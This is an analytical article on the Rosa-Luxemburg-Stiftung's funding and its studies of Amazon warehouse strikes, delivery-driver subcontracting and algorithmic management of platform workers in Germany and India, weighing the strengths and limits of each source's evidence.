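# The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's research and support on platform labour and Amazon organizing

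## The foundation and its interest in Amazon and platform work

The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung is a German political foundation close to Die Linke, a democratic socialist party with seats in the federal parliament. It runs political education, publishes research, awards scholarships and supports projects in Germany and abroad. Since 2015 it has published studies of work at Amazon and on labour platforms such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps, and it has brought Amazon workers from several countries together. Its authors ask how companies use software to direct and watch workers, and what workers can do about it.

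### A party's foundation, paid from the federal budget

Although called a foundation, the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung is legally a registered association and has no endowment. East German academics set it up in 1990 as their institutes were closing, and it is funded mostly by federal grants. According to the history it published for its 35th anniversary in 2025, these grants came to 2.1 million euros in 1999, shortly after Die Linke's predecessor party had won more than five percent of the vote, compared with 78.5 million in 2019 and 74.3 million in 2024.

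Each of the longer-established parties in German federal politics has a foundation of this kind. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the annual budget act was not a sufficient legal basis for their grants, as the law professor Sina Fontana (2023) explained to the Bundestag in her *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Finanzierung politischer Stiftungen*. That November the Bundestag passed a special law, the *Gesetz zur Finanzierung politischer Stiftungen aus dem Bundeshaushalt* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2023). A foundation qualifies only if its party has entered the Bundestag as a full parliamentary group at least three times in a row. A foundation that has already received grants for two terms can remain eligible for one term while its party is out of parliament.

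The size of the grant depends on the party's average result over the last four federal elections. Die Linke won 8.6, 9.2, 4.9 and 8.8 percent between 2013 and 2025, an average of just under 7.9. Votes for parties without an eligible foundation are excluded, so the foundation's share from 2026 is 8.5 percent, according to the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Finanzierung der parteinahen Stiftungen im Jahr 2024* (Bundesregierung, 2025). The share was 9.9 percent in 2024. Before the party recovered in the February 2025 election, management and staff were negotiating on the assumption that 80 full-time posts would be cut.

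The foundation has a direct financial interest in Die Linke's election results, although it may not campaign for the party. The law requires it to be independent both formally and in practice, and its educational work must be open to everyone. People move between the two organisations. Ines Schwerdtner and Jan van Aken, whom Die Linke elected as co-chairs in 2024, had both worked for the foundation.

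About 300 people work for the foundation in Germany and abroad. The Berlin head office houses the departments for social analysis and political education, scholarships and international work. Legally independent regional foundations operate in the federal states, where volunteers do most of the work, largely with money passed on by the Berlin office. The national organisation also keeps staffed offices in most states as a link to these foundations, according to the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation's *Department of Regional Coordination* page. Abroad, it has offices in more than twenty places. In the Bundesregierung's *Auslandsaktivitäten politischer Stiftungen aus Deutschland* (2025), the government says that the political foundations choose their foreign projects themselves, with its consent and funding. In 2024, the foundation drew 69.4 million euros from the five main budget lines, of which about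 40 million paid for work outside Germany.

The Amazon publications came from all of these levels. In 2015 the foundation published *Der lange Kampf der Amazon-Beschäftigten*, a study by the journalists Jörn Boewe and Johannes Schulten. An English edition, *The Long Struggle of the Amazon Employees*, appeared in Brussels in 2019, and the New York office also offered it to trade unionists in North America. The regional foundation in Thuringia and a trade-union education body there helped produce Boewe, Morgenroth and Schulten's *Amazons letzte Meile* ("Amazon's Last Mile"), about a single delivery site near Erfurt.

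People inside the foundation have argued since the beginning about whether its job is teaching or research. The Amazon work was meant to be both. Staff printed a study, then took it to events at the struck warehouses to discuss it with the workers it described.

### Why Amazon

In April 2013 the service-sector union ver.di called Amazon's first strike anywhere, at its warehouses in the small town of Bad Hersfeld. Fanny Zeise, who handled labour and trade unions at the foundation, gave a broader reason for its interest in Amazon in her foreword to the second German edition, Boewe and Schulten (2019). She wrote that unions would increasingly face the kinds of challenges they met at Amazon, and named the company's hostility to unions, its attempts to divide the workforce, constant surveillance and the insecurity of temporary contracts.

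Boewe and Schulten had made the economic part of this argument in 2015. An online retailer needs no sales staff, so most of the work moves into warehouses and delivery. They argued that Amazon was setting standards there that its competitors would follow. They also called the strike a laboratory, because if unions could learn to resist at Amazon, they could apply those lessons in other growing industries. Barthel and Rottenbach (2017), in the journal *PROKLA*, likewise saw Amazon as a preview of the conditions under which a growing share of workers would soon live.

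Karen Jaehrling's *Amazon ist kein Vorreiter* ("Amazon Is Not a Pioneer") disputes the view that Amazon leads the way, drawing on a case study at one of Amazon's German competitors. If other retailers developed similar methods independently, a union victory at Amazon would do less to stop their use elsewhere than the foundation hoped, though Amazon would still be a sensible place to study the methods.

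Labour platforms raise the same worry more sharply, because software assigns the work and workers often have no legal employer. The expectation that their methods would spread has some support from outside the left. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, whose governance includes employers and unions, reports in *Platform work* that ordinary workplaces increasingly use management practices from the platform economy, though it treats this as an emerging trend that needs more research.

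### Platform work and control by software

Platform work is paid work that an app or website assigns or brokers, using an algorithm to match clients with workers. Eurofound classifies it by whether people do the task online or at a physical place, and by how much the algorithm controls. For example, a food courier whose app assigns each order works on location under tight control, while a freelance programmer who finds clients through a website works online and can usually negotiate.

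Click work, which means small paid online tasks such as labelling images or checking content, is one of the more tightly controlled kinds of platform work. Most of the 3,830 online platform workers Eurofound surveyed in 15 EU countries were selling skilled professional services, so click work is less typical than it may seem.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor or rate work, or to discipline workers. It does not require a platform. A warehouse worker with an ordinary employment contract can take every instruction from a handheld scanner. Digital Taylorism is narrower and means splitting work into small timed steps that digital devices prescribe and record. It is named after Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory work with a stopwatch around 1900. Using an app to rank ride-hailing drivers by customer ratings is algorithmic management but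 hardly digital Taylorism, because it does little to break driving into smaller steps.

A worker's options for dealing with any of this depend heavily on the contract, and three people who handle the same parcel or meal may have very different legal positions. A picker in a fulfilment centre, one of the large warehouses where Amazon stores and packs goods, is typically a permanent or temporary Amazon employee, so the picker's union knows whom to bargain with. A driver who collects parcels at a delivery station, the smaller site that serves one district, often works for a subcontractor. The subcontractor signs the contract and owes the wages, even where Amazon determines much of the working day. A self-employed courier has a client or a platform but formally no employer, and so lacks most of the protection that labour law gives employees.

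Misclassification means treating someone as self-employed who in fact works like an employee. In October 2024 the EU adopted a directive on platform work that is meant to make the correct status easier to establish and algorithmic management more transparent. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. For people who really are self-employed, competition law can restrict agreements about what they charge, because it treats them as independent businesses. The European Commission issued guidelines on their collective agreements in 2022.

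### Collective agreements, works councils and minority strikes

In Germany, unions and employers set pay and conditions in collective agreements, binding contracts that they negotiate without the state. ver.di wants Amazon to accept the terms that apply in retail and mail order. Amazon has maintained that it uses the logistics industry's agreement as a guide, but it has refused to sign or even negotiate a collective agreement. The dispute over which industry Amazon belongs to is about money. Ulrich Dalibor, then ver.di's head of retail, wrote in the 2015 foreword that logistics wages in Germany are lower than retail wages. He added that in the United States, where he said logistics wages are higher, Amazon insists that it is a retailer.

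A works council is formally separate from the union. The staff of a workplace elect it, and it has legal rights in dealing with management, but it cannot call a strike. Union members and colleagues who oppose the union can both stand for election. By 2019 every German Amazon warehouse had a works council, but Boewe and Schulten found that few councils had a stable union majority, and some had split into pro-union and pro-company factions.

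Fixed-term contracts end on an agreed date without any dismissal, so a worker who hopes for a renewal has a reason not to join a strike. Boewe and Schulten reported very high shares of such contracts, especially at the newer sites.

Ver.di could strike at Amazon without having most of the workforce as members. A German union can call a strike for a collective agreement with the members it has, and colleagues outside the union may join. In the United States, a union usually has to show majority support in a workplace before the employer must bargain with it. At Bad Hersfeld, Leipzig, Rheinberg and Werne, between 30 and 50 percent of permanent employees belonged to ver.di in 2019. On a good day half a shift or more might strike, but Boewe and Schulten still called these minority strikes. Amazon could keep the warehouses running with those who stayed at work, and it also moved orders to Poland,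 the Czech Republic and France.

### Research by a supporter

The foundation studies these conflicts and openly supports the workers in them. One goal on its *About Us* page is to give "impulses and inspiration to independent socialist political action". Boewe and Schulten write as observers in solidarity with the strikers, and in 2015 they said one aim of their study was to work out useful forms of political support. A ver.di official wrote the study's first foreword. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, wrote a foreword to the second edition and thanked the foundation there for its critical work on Amazon.

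The main benefit is access. Boewe and Schulten sat in on union meetings and interviewed strikers, officials and members of local solidarity groups. People in a long dispute are more likely to talk about tactics, quarrels and intimidation to someone they trust, and an outsider who came through Amazon's press office would probably have heard much less.

The drawback is the choice of interviewees. Boewe and Schulten list union officials, shop-floor activists, solidarity groups and experts, and say that all of them had something to do with the conflict. They do not list Amazon managers or workers who opposed the strike as separate groups, and Amazon's view comes largely from statements to the press. Yet they acknowledge that large groups of employees were indifferent to the union or rejected it. A striker's account of why a colleague did not join the strike is evidence of what strikers believe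 about their colleagues, but the colleague might give another reason.

Sympathy can also affect how researchers interpret undisputed facts. By 2019 the strikers had stopped work on more than 300 days without getting a collective agreement. The social scientist Stefan Sell had already advised ver.di to suspend the strikes and recruit more members first. Boewe and Schulten report his advice but counter it by pointing to the lively union groups they found inside the warehouses. They also count regular pay rises since the dispute began among its successes. The strikes may well have caused some of those rises, but a company that needs to recruit has other reasons to pay more, and researchers cannot separate these causes by interviewing activists.

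The research still has value, and it is most credible when researchers report findings that are awkward for their own side. Boewe and Schulten, for example, write that the strikers had come no noticeably closer to their goal. Claims about the whole workforce are less reliable when they depend on the word of its most committed members.

These sources also differ in what their evidence can show. The Boewe and Schulten study is based on interviews and observation, which can show how a warehouse or a strike works from day to day but are a poor guide to how many people share a view. A survey of Amazon workers such as Sabrina Apicella's can measure opinions and reach people who do not strike, though only those who choose to answer. The Erfurt study describes one delivery station in detail, but studies of other sites are needed to show whether it is typical. *Digital Bosses* covers several sectors,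 which allows comparisons that a study of a single site cannot, usually with less detail on each. Accounts of meetings, including those of the grassroots network Amazon Workers International, can establish who came and what they demanded, but not whether anything changed in the warehouses afterwards, which a meeting's organisers are seldom the best people to judge.

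## Interviews and a survey in Amazon's warehouses

Boewe and Schulten based the first edition of *The Long Struggle of the Amazon Employees* on 23 interviews between August and October 2015 and on visits to union meetings. For the updated German edition of 2019, they questioned eleven more trade unionists and two experts on Amazon. They also polled nine shop stewards at Bad Hersfeld, volunteers who represent the union inside the workplace.

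The second round of research led them to qualify some of their earlier claims. In 2015 they had written that many people worked at Amazon because they lacked alternatives nearby. By 2019 unemployment in Germany was so low that they questioned this, and they doubted whether Amazon could still find enough people willing to wait two years for a permanent contract.

### From the login to the feedback talk

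In this account, control of workers begins when they log in. Each work station for receiving, storing, picking, packing or loading goods has a small computer. Workers sign in with a personal Amazon ID, so anything the computer records can be linked to a named worker.

Pickers, who fetch ordered items from the shelves, carry a handheld scanner that directs them to the next item. The sociologists Philipp Staab and Oliver Nachtwey compared such scanners to mobile assembly lines because the devices tie people who work far apart to one technical system that sets their tasks in detail. At Winsen, near Hamburg, robots have brought whole shelves to the pickers since 2017.

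The scanner also keeps a timed record, so supervisors can see how fast someone works and when there are gaps, for reasons such as going to the toilet, chatting or resting. Amazon compares workers and departments with benchmarks that shift as performance changes. According to Boewe and Schulten, people below the average become known as underperformers, and supervisors call anyone who is too slow or has gaps in the record to a feedback talk.

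They obtained one such record from 2014, in which management notifies an employee in writing that she was inactive from 07:13 to 07:14 and has breached her contractual duty to work. This is the best evidence in this part of the study because it does not depend on a striker's memory. It proves that someone in management treated a single minute as a breach of contract, but one document cannot show how often that happened.

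A bad feedback talk is a greater threat to fixed-term workers than to permanent employees, because Amazon can let a fixed-term contract run out. A shop steward in Leipzig said that fixed-term workers had up to three talks a week, and that managers used them to find out who was critical of the company. At Brieselang, near Berlin, Amazon let the contracts of three ver.di members of the works council expire in early 2015, and the union lost its majority on the council. A union official said that Amazon had renewed their contracts several times before, and that they got bad ratings only after they became active on the council. According to the official, Amazon saw no connection. Employers do not have to give a reason for letting a contract expire, so neither version is easy to prove.

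A works council can interrupt this sequence. In 2016 the council at Bad Hersfeld ended the compulsory talks, and since then managers there have been allowed to give feedback from performance data only if an employee asks for it.

### Averages and sickness absence

Boewe and Schulten also object to the comparison by arguing that it is mathematically impossible for all workers, or even most of them, to be above average. They are right that not all workers can exceed the mean, but most can. If four workers have rates of 100, 100, 100 and 40, the mean is 85 and three of the four exceed it. The claim about "most" holds for the median, the middle value, which no more than half the group can exceed.

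The error barely weakens their larger point that such comparisons put pressure on people as well as organising the work. A moving average can do this even when most workers are above it. Suppose four pickers handle 80, 90, 100 and 110 items an hour, so that the mean is 95. The two slower ones speed up to 95 and the others carry on as before. The mean is now 100, and both are below average again. If they reach 100, the mean rises to 102.5, and the third picker, who has not slowed down, is now below it too. If those below average keep speeding up to reach it, everyone approaches 110, the pace of the fastest. With a fixed target of 95, the two slower pickers would not have had to speed up again after the first step.

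Staff turnover can have the same effect. If the slowest picker's contract expires and the replacement manages 95, the mean rises from 95 to 98.75 although nobody has sped up. All this is only a possible mechanism. Boewe and Schulten call Amazon's benchmarks dynamic but give no formula for them.

Boewe and Schulten's comparison of sickness rates is weaker. There are no official figures for Amazon, so they quote ver.di's estimate that up to 20 percent of staff were off sick and compare it with an average of 4.28 percent for all employees in Germany in 2018. The first number is a maximum, perhaps from one warehouse in a bad month, while the second is a national average for a whole year and includes many office workers. A fair comparison would need the yearly average at Amazon and the same figure for other warehouses. They do say that absence at Amazon was far higher than usual in retail and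 logistics, but they give no number for either sector.

Absence was probably high all the same, given how much Amazon offered to reduce it. In 2016 the company introduced a bonus of up to ten percent of monthly gross pay for workers with few sick days, but paid it only if the team as a whole reached a certain attendance rate. This gives colleagues a reason to resent whoever is ill. Some works councils managed to weaken or block the bonus.

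### Who strikes

The sociologist Sabrina Apicella questioned both strikers and non-strikers for her study *Amazon in Leipzig*, subtitled "On the reasons (not) to strike", which the foundation published in 2016. She described two milieus among the Leipzig staff. People in the "vertical" milieu were proud to belong to Amazon, considered the monitoring legitimate and rejected the union. Those in the "horizontal" milieu valued solidarity and a say in decisions, and supported the union's aims.

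Employees from the first milieu had already spoken out in December 2013, when more than 1,000 workers in Bad Hersfeld and Leipzig signed petitions against the strike and against ver.di's portrayal of their work. Ver.di suspected management of organising the petitions. Boewe and Schulten report that Leipzig workers saw supporters collecting signatures during working hours, which Amazon would not normally tolerate, but Boewe and Schulten found no proof that the company was behind it. They think ver.di's first explanation was too simple, and they were more troubled that such a campaign could find an audience at all. By 2019 the "Pro Amazon" groups had largely disappeared.

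Apicella's later article with Helmut Hildebrandt, *Divided we stand* (2019), uses a different sample, of 223 employees. It uses logistic regression to estimate how the odds of taking part in strikes change with one factor while the other factors in the model stay the same. Dissatisfaction with the work, a permanent contract and trust in the union were each associated with striking.

Pay mattered much less than the other three factors, which surprised Apicella because ver.di's main demand was for retail wages. In an interview printed in the 2019 edition of the Boewe and Schulten study, she said that strikers and non-strikers were both fairly satisfied with their pay, though strikers somewhat less so. Political views had hardly any connection with attitudes to the union, and age, gender and origin did not keep people from striking. She advised ver.di to start from what annoyed people about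 the work itself.

A survey that questions people only once cannot show whether workers strike because they trust the union or come to trust it by striking. Dissatisfaction, too, may be a result of striking as well as a reason for it. Eight of the nine stewards in the Bad Hersfeld poll said that union members or strikers faced disadvantages, mostly unpopular tasks and poor chances of promotion, and a worker who has to do such tasks after a strike will probably like the job less. The direction is clearer for contracts, since nobody gets a permanent contract by striking, but permanent staff have usually been there longer and have had more time to get to know the union. The sample also excludes people who disliked the job so much that they left.

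The result on pay is also hard to interpret because wages had risen since the strikes began. If the strikes helped to raise wages, they also caused some of the satisfaction Apicella measured. To separate these effects, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a strike.

### What the strikes achieved

Ver.di mostly called strikes of one to five days, often at several sites at once, hoping to delay deliveries. Amazon could soften the effect by moving orders to other warehouses, but only to a limited extent, because each stocks only certain kinds of goods. Workers in Leipzig reported that before a strike, managers moved known strikers from the loading docks, where their absence would be most disruptive, to picking and packing. At Bad Hersfeld, managers trained other workers to take over such posts when needed. Some sites paid those who kept working about 100 euros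 extra in the Christmas season.

Turnover also weakened the union. One ver.di official guessed that only a quarter of those who had gone on strike in 2013 were still there in 2019. Amazon's *Opening remarks to European Parliament Committee on Employment and Social Affairs* state that around half of the company's German logistics staff have stayed for more than five years. The two figures are compatible because the first covers strikers and the second covers the whole workforce at a later date. The first matters more to the union, which has to explain itself to each new intake. The union could not yet strike at the newest warehouses, such as Dortmund and Winsen.

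Nobody outside Amazon knows how much the strikes cost it. Ver.di placed test orders and reported delays, but Amazon has always denied that the strikes affected deliveries. Its head in Germany, Ralf Kleber, said in 2015 that black ice caused him far more trouble than ver.di.

Boewe and Schulten nevertheless credit the union and the works councils with several gains. Ver.di calculated that wages at Bad Hersfeld rose by eight percent between 2011 and 2015, much faster than before. Since 2013 Amazon has paid a Christmas bonus of 400 euros, which it calls voluntary. Amazon also installed cooling systems after workers had collapsed in the summer heat, and added height-adjustable tables, more break rooms and extra security gates to shorten the queues at the start of breaks.

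The evidence that the strikes won these concessions is stronger for some than for others. The bonus is one of the strongest cases. A shop steward recalled that management refused to negotiate about it and agreed only after the strikes, and the timing fits that account. A works council ended the compulsory feedback talks, so the strikes played at most an indirect part. Wages did not rise faster as the strikes went on. Between 2015 and 2018, the hourly rate after two years' service rose about four percent, from 12.52 to 13.04 euros. A ver.di official estimated that monthly pay was still 250 to 450 euros below the retail agreement because Amazon paid smaller bonuses for things like late shifts. Boewe and Schulten themselves place most of the concessions in the early years of the dispute, and they concede that surveillance and pressure to perform were as high as ever.

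### Strike now or recruit first

Stefan Sell's advice to suspend the strikes and recruit more members first has some support in the history of Bad Hersfeld. In early 2011, ver.di had 79 members there. It then assigned two organisers to work only on the two local warehouses for 13 months, and by spring 2013, before the first strike, almost 1,000 of the 3,400 employees had joined.

Boewe and Schulten could point to the lively union groups they had found, and to membership and strike participation, which had both been growing since about 2018. If people join a union because they see it act, the union could lose members by pausing the strikes. But the four tasks they set out for the union at the end of the 2019 edition are closer to Sell's view than their defence of the strikes suggests. The first is to keep up with Amazon's expansion by sending professional organisers to each new warehouse and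 offering something to fixed-term workers who cannot yet risk a strike. The second is to train the volunteers at the stronger sites, if possible together with workers from other companies' warehouses nearby. Both tasks would build up the union, and Boewe and Schulten say there will be no breakthrough without more money for this work. They disagree with Sell only about whether to keep striking in the meantime.

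Their third task is to strike more effectively. They favour closer links between activists across borders and short-notice walkouts in the middle of a shift, which leave managers no time to move orders or people.

The fourth is to look beyond the warehouses, because Amazon can cover losses from a strike with profits made elsewhere. They write that more than 70 percent of Amazon's profits come from outside online retail, above all from its cloud computing division, AWS. Their own figures for 2018 put AWS's share at 59 percent, or 7.29 billion of 12.42 billion dollars. The retail business outside the United States lost 2.14 billion dollars that year. A company that accepts such losses to grow will not give in because of a few late parcels in Germany. They therefore advise organising at AWS and along the supply chain, and seeking allies among people who oppose Amazon for other reasons, such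 as its effect on cities or the climate.

Amazon has responded that it does not need a union to talk to its staff. In 2013 its vice-president Dave Clark said that every permanent employee in Germany was also a co-owner, and that ver.di was not part of this relationship. Boewe and Schulten dismiss this as ideology and point out that many of these employees had joined ver.di.

### The parliamentary visit of October 2026

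Ver.di apparently still had no collective agreement with Amazon in late 2026, more than thirteen years after the first strike. In October, workers told visiting members of the European Parliament that Amazon kept rejecting their efforts to reach collective agreements, according to the centre-left S&D Group's *S&Ds: Amazon must stop ruthless surveillance of workers and union busting!*. When asked about this, managers said they much preferred to settle things directly with employees.

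Amazon had called off an earlier visit in 2023 and declined invitations to hearings, and in 2024 the Parliament withdrew its lobbyists' access badges. The Parliament restored the badges in May 2026, after Amazon had attended a hearing. At the end of October, seven members of the employment committee toured fulfilment centres in Dortmund, Mönchengladbach and Katowice in Poland.

Their leader was Li Andersson of Finland's Left Alliance, which sits in the same parliamentary group as Die Linke. In *Wie überwacht Amazon seine Beschäftigten?* ("How Does Amazon Monitor Its Employees?"), an article written with Johannes Anttila for the left-wing magazine *Jacobin*, Andersson (2026) reports that managers, when asked about surveillance, called the accusation a misunderstanding. They said that Amazon measured work processes but never individual employees, and that it was the supervisor's job to help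 anyone who fell behind. A supervisor must know who has fallen behind to do this, but could in principle find out by watching people work.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said in Walsroder Zeitung's *Arbeiten gegen den Countdown* (2026) ("Working Against the Countdown") that she had seen a countdown in seconds run on a screen after a worker scanned an item. The highly automated site also had a game in which workers could compete to be the fastest. Such a countdown sets the worker's pace whether or not Amazon stores the result under their name. Van Sparrentak added that workers had no idea which data determined their speed. A ver.di official had similarly told Boewe and Schulten that Amazon presented its criteria as scientific but nobody could understand them.

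In Dortmund the visitors were told that workers who missed their targets only had neutral feedback talks. Adrian Zempel, who chairs the works council there, said that in the United States, Canada and Poland missed targets could lead to partly automated warnings, which German labour law does not allow. He said that workers in Dortmund still took the talks seriously. Boewe and Schulten described such talks in 2019, and they continue, at least in Dortmund.

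The committee's official report on the visit found that managers' accounts differed starkly from those of workers and union leaders, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026). The delegates reported seeing demanding physical work and a faster pace linked to automation. Andersson told the paper that "the faster you work, you are rewarded with having to work even faster". A moving average would have this effect, though she was passing on what workers had told her and had not seen the calculation.

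Amazon told The Brussels Times that it was proud of its working conditions and dealt constructively with works councils every day. It also said that employees are allowed to join a union and that the contrary belief is a common misconception. The complaint, however, was about Amazon's refusal to bargain with the unions they join.

Andersson and van Sparrentak had no part in the foundation's interviews and questioned Amazon's managers directly, so their account of the pace of work adds evidence beyond the strikers' accounts. However, both come from parties that want stricter rules for companies like Amazon, and a guided tour of three warehouses is a small sample. The visit did not clarify how Amazon calculates its targets.

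## Studies of delivery drivers, ride-hailing and online task work

Parcels go from the warehouses to drivers, most of whom work for subcontractors. Boewe and colleagues examined how Amazon directs these drivers at the Erfurt-Stotternheim delivery station, which serves Thuringia and nearby cities such as Leipzig and Halle.

### Case files from Erfurt

The station opened in September 2019. Around 120 people worked inside at first, many of them hired through temp agencies. By August 2021, about 600 drivers from some 17 delivery firms were collecting parcels there. A few dozen self-employed drivers took extra shifts through the Amazon Flex app.

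Most of the evidence comes from the accounts of more than 150 people who worked at or around the station and sought help from the advice centres of the DGB-Bildungswerk Thüringen between late 2019 and 2021. This trade-union education body helped produce the study, and Tina Morgenroth coordinates its project for workers from other EU countries. Most drivers were men, and an estimated 90 percent had a migration background. Many had come from Romania or Poland or were refugees, and had little chance of finding other work quickly.

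People go to an advice centre when something has gone wrong, so their cases can show that a practice occurred, even at several firms, but not what share of the 600 drivers it affected. Boewe and colleagues therefore describe the offences they list as indications of breaches of the law on working time, the minimum wage, sick pay and social insurance. They print no reply from Amazon or the delivery firms. A survey would have had problems too, because these drivers change jobs often, may not read German and have reason to fear losing their work.

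### How Amazon directs another firm's drivers

The Flex app gives drivers a route and delivery instructions and records their hours. Both self-employed drivers and subcontractors' drivers use it. A second app, Mentor, also logs working time. But a handwritten slip, which the driver gives to the dispatcher at the end of the shift, is the most important document in a wage dispute. Advisers told drivers to photograph the slip because the app's record was often wrong and some supervisors told drivers to switch off time recording when a shift ran too long.

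Drivers could be "blocked" from working, without pay, for days or weeks after a lost parcel, an accident or poor customer ratings. Boewe and colleagues write that Amazon itself often started these blocks. Drivers could also be blocked for changing subcontractors, which Amazon justified as a way to prevent them from working for several firms at once. Some drivers said they could change subcontractors only after signing away outstanding wages or holiday.

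The ver.di official responsible for Thuringia thought unpaid blocks were illegal because the employer was refusing work it had a contractual duty to accept. If he is right, the driver can claim the lost wages from the subcontractor, even if Amazon ordered the block. A driver who complains to one company can then easily be sent to the other.

Thuringia's data protection commissioner gave a preliminary opinion in December 2020, based on the advice centres' account. He saw no need for subcontractors to pass drivers' personal data to Amazon, and thought that doing so would make Amazon a "quasi-employer". Nobody had yet inspected the subcontractors' records, so the opinion was not a finding against any company.

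### Who pays for a delay

Many drivers earned a flat rate of 75 to 85 euros a day. At the early 2021 minimum wage of 9.50 euros an hour, 85 euros covers just under nine hours, but shifts often lasted twelve hours or more. A twelve-hour shift paid between 6.25 and 7.08 euros an hour. When drivers spend an extra hour in the loading queue, they get home later but the delivery firm pays no more in wages, so it has little reason to press Amazon for a shorter queue.

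Drivers also paid their own traffic fines, often with a 25-euro "processing fee" on top. One firm deducted 750 euros from a driver's wages for a wing mirror, almost nine days' pay at the higher flat rate. Another driver earned 1,800 euros a month, 300 of it in cash. The firm paid no social insurance contributions on the cash, so the driver gained no pension rights from it.

Flex drivers earned a much higher hourly rate, 25 euros, but Amazon gave them tours of at most four hours. Someone who worked six days a week earned about 2,600 euros a month and had to pay for the car, fuel and health insurance out of that. Drivers learned their destination and number of parcels only when they arrived at the station. Boewe and colleagues suspect that the drivers were misclassified as self-employed, because Amazon organised their work much as an employer would.

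They call the subcontractors' abuses an inevitable result of price pressure from Amazon. This is plausible, but they give no figures for what Amazon pays per route or parcel. Their interview about Switzerland also suggests that such abuses can occur without Amazon's technology. There the parcel company DPD, which belongs to the French post office, delivers through about 70 small firms, and the union Unia documented unpaid overtime and excessively long days. In the shorter English edition, *Amazon's Last Mile*, Boewe and Schulten acknowledge that Amazon did not invent subcontracting in parcel delivery, but argue that it combines subcontracting with digital monitoring in a way that only a huge technology company can.

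The blocks best illustrate what that combination adds. A driver who falls out with a small firm can normally go to another, but a driver whom Amazon bars from the station can't work for any of the 17 firms. Drivers also described blacklists shared by several firms.

The study's demands follow fairly directly from its cases. Because of the unpaid hours and cash wages, Boewe and colleagues want customs officers and labour inspectors to inspect subcontractors jointly, with interpreters. They want the pension insurance authority to examine the status of Flex drivers, and data protection authorities to examine the transfer of data to Amazon. They also want toilets and a break room for drivers who had to relieve themselves at the roadside. When a subcontractor withholds the minimum wage, they want Amazon to pay. German law already provides for this liability, so they want it to work in practice,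 starting with clear information about which Amazon company in Germany a driver has to claim from.

### The Indian studies

The foundation's most detailed work outside Germany on how software controls workers comes from India. *Digital Bosses* (Madhulika T, Sanjay and Vaidya, 2025), published in March 2025, combines earlier research with interviews with workers in ride-hailing, food delivery, home services and warehouses. IT for Change, the Indian organisation that published the report with the National Law School in Bengaluru, credits it to the foundation and the Fair, Green and Global Alliance, a network of campaigning organisations. *There's no ghost in the machine!* (Sanjay, Chami and colleagues, 2025), a field study supported by the foundation, followed that December. It draws on interviews and group discussions with 26 workers and five union organisers between late 2024 and early 2025.

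The paper, whose title states its thesis, rejects the idea of an autonomous robot boss and treats algorithmic management as a combination of software and the people who design, run and defend it. The table shows what workers in the field study described. "Contest" here means that a worker can get someone to reconsider a decision.

| Work | Data the software uses | What it affects | What workers can see or contest |
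|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon warehouse in Manesar, near Delhi | Scans, idle time, ID card | Warnings and, through the personnel department, dismissal | They sign the warning but have no say in it; complaints go into an app where personnel staff can hide them |
| Home services (Urban Company) | Ratings, cancellations, customers' complaints | Type and number of jobs, penalties, suspension | They see their rating but not the criteria for better-paid jobs |
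| Food delivery (Swiggy, Zomato) | Location, hours online, ratings, cancellations | Orders, access to shifts, bonuses | They see their tier and bonus target but not why an order went to someone else |
| Ride-hailing (Namma Yatri) | Cancelled rides | Number of rides on offer | The driver cannot give a reason for cancelling |

Pay is especially hard to check. Madhulika T and colleagues report that platforms calculate it from the time, day, distance, demand and the worker's behaviour, but keep changing how much each factor counts. Pay for two identical trips can therefore differ, and a worker cannot tell whether the difference is a mistake or the result of a new formula. The platforms also deactivate some accounts automatically, without notifying the worker or giving a reason.

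### One job at Urban Company

Urban Company sends cleaners, beauticians and other workers to customers' homes. Since 2023 its workers have been able to switch on "auto-acceptance". The software then assigns them bookings they cannot decline and determines how many jobs they do that day. The company says this saves workers time looking for work. A union organiser acknowledged that they might earn more, but said they could hardly take breaks.

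Workers told Sanjay and colleagues that the app let them cancel a booking without a penalty only for an accident, or for illness with a doctor's note. The app accepted the note only for the day written on it. Workers who cancel in other cases pay a penalty and may lose access to their account.

If the worker keeps the appointment, the customer can still report a problem, but only by choosing from a short list. Customers often pick "Professional not reachable" because nothing else fits, and this counts against the worker. Another worker missed a job because a technical fault kept the notification from reaching him. The app recorded the job as missed and the company penalised him. When he complained, staff said they could not help because he had not accepted the job.

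When a job is completed, the worker gets paid and the customer leaves a rating. One man, whose rating had never been below 4.8 out of 5, said that good ratings had not brought him more money, while bad ones led to punishment. He and his colleagues found this irrational, but a simple cut-off would explain it. If the company penalises workers rated below, say, 4.5 and treats everyone else alike, a rise from 4.8 to 5 changes nothing, while a fall to 4.4 brings a penalty. Such a rule may be harsh, but it would be easy for the company to explain.

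### Targets in Manesar

Amazon's software in Manesar is called ADAPT, short for Associate Development and Performance Tracker. Workers who scanned goods had a target of 1,200 items an hour, or one every three seconds, and said they also had to load the items onto a truck. They earned at most 18,000 rupees a month.

One worker said discipline had become stricter. Three negative feedbacks used to lead to a formal ADAPT warning, and three warnings to dismissal and a ban from all Amazon warehouses. Now managers issue the warning directly. If three warnings still lead to dismissal, the process takes three steps instead of nine.

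UNI Global Union's 2024 survey of 1,838 Indian warehouse workers supports the complaint about targets. Four in five said their targets were difficult or very difficult to reach. UNI ran the survey with an association of Amazon workers, so although Sanjay and colleagues describe it as independent corroboration, it is independent only of the interviews they conducted themselves.

### What workers can infer about the software

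Zomato couriers in Bengaluru said that when they were close to the number of orders needed for a bonus, the app gave the next order to someone several kilometres away so that the company would not have to pay the bonus.

The company would have a motive to withhold orders from couriers who are close to the bonus. If three couriers share 30 orders and the bonus starts at 12, the company pays two bonuses when two of them deliver 12 each and the third delivers six, but none when each delivers ten. But a rule that favours whoever has waited longest for an order would also spread the work evenly, and a courier who is close to the bonus has usually just had several orders. The couriers may therefore be right about the pattern but wrong about the reason. To find out, a researcher would need the platform's records to compare couriers who had waited equally long at the same distance, some of them one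 order short of the bonus and others far from it.

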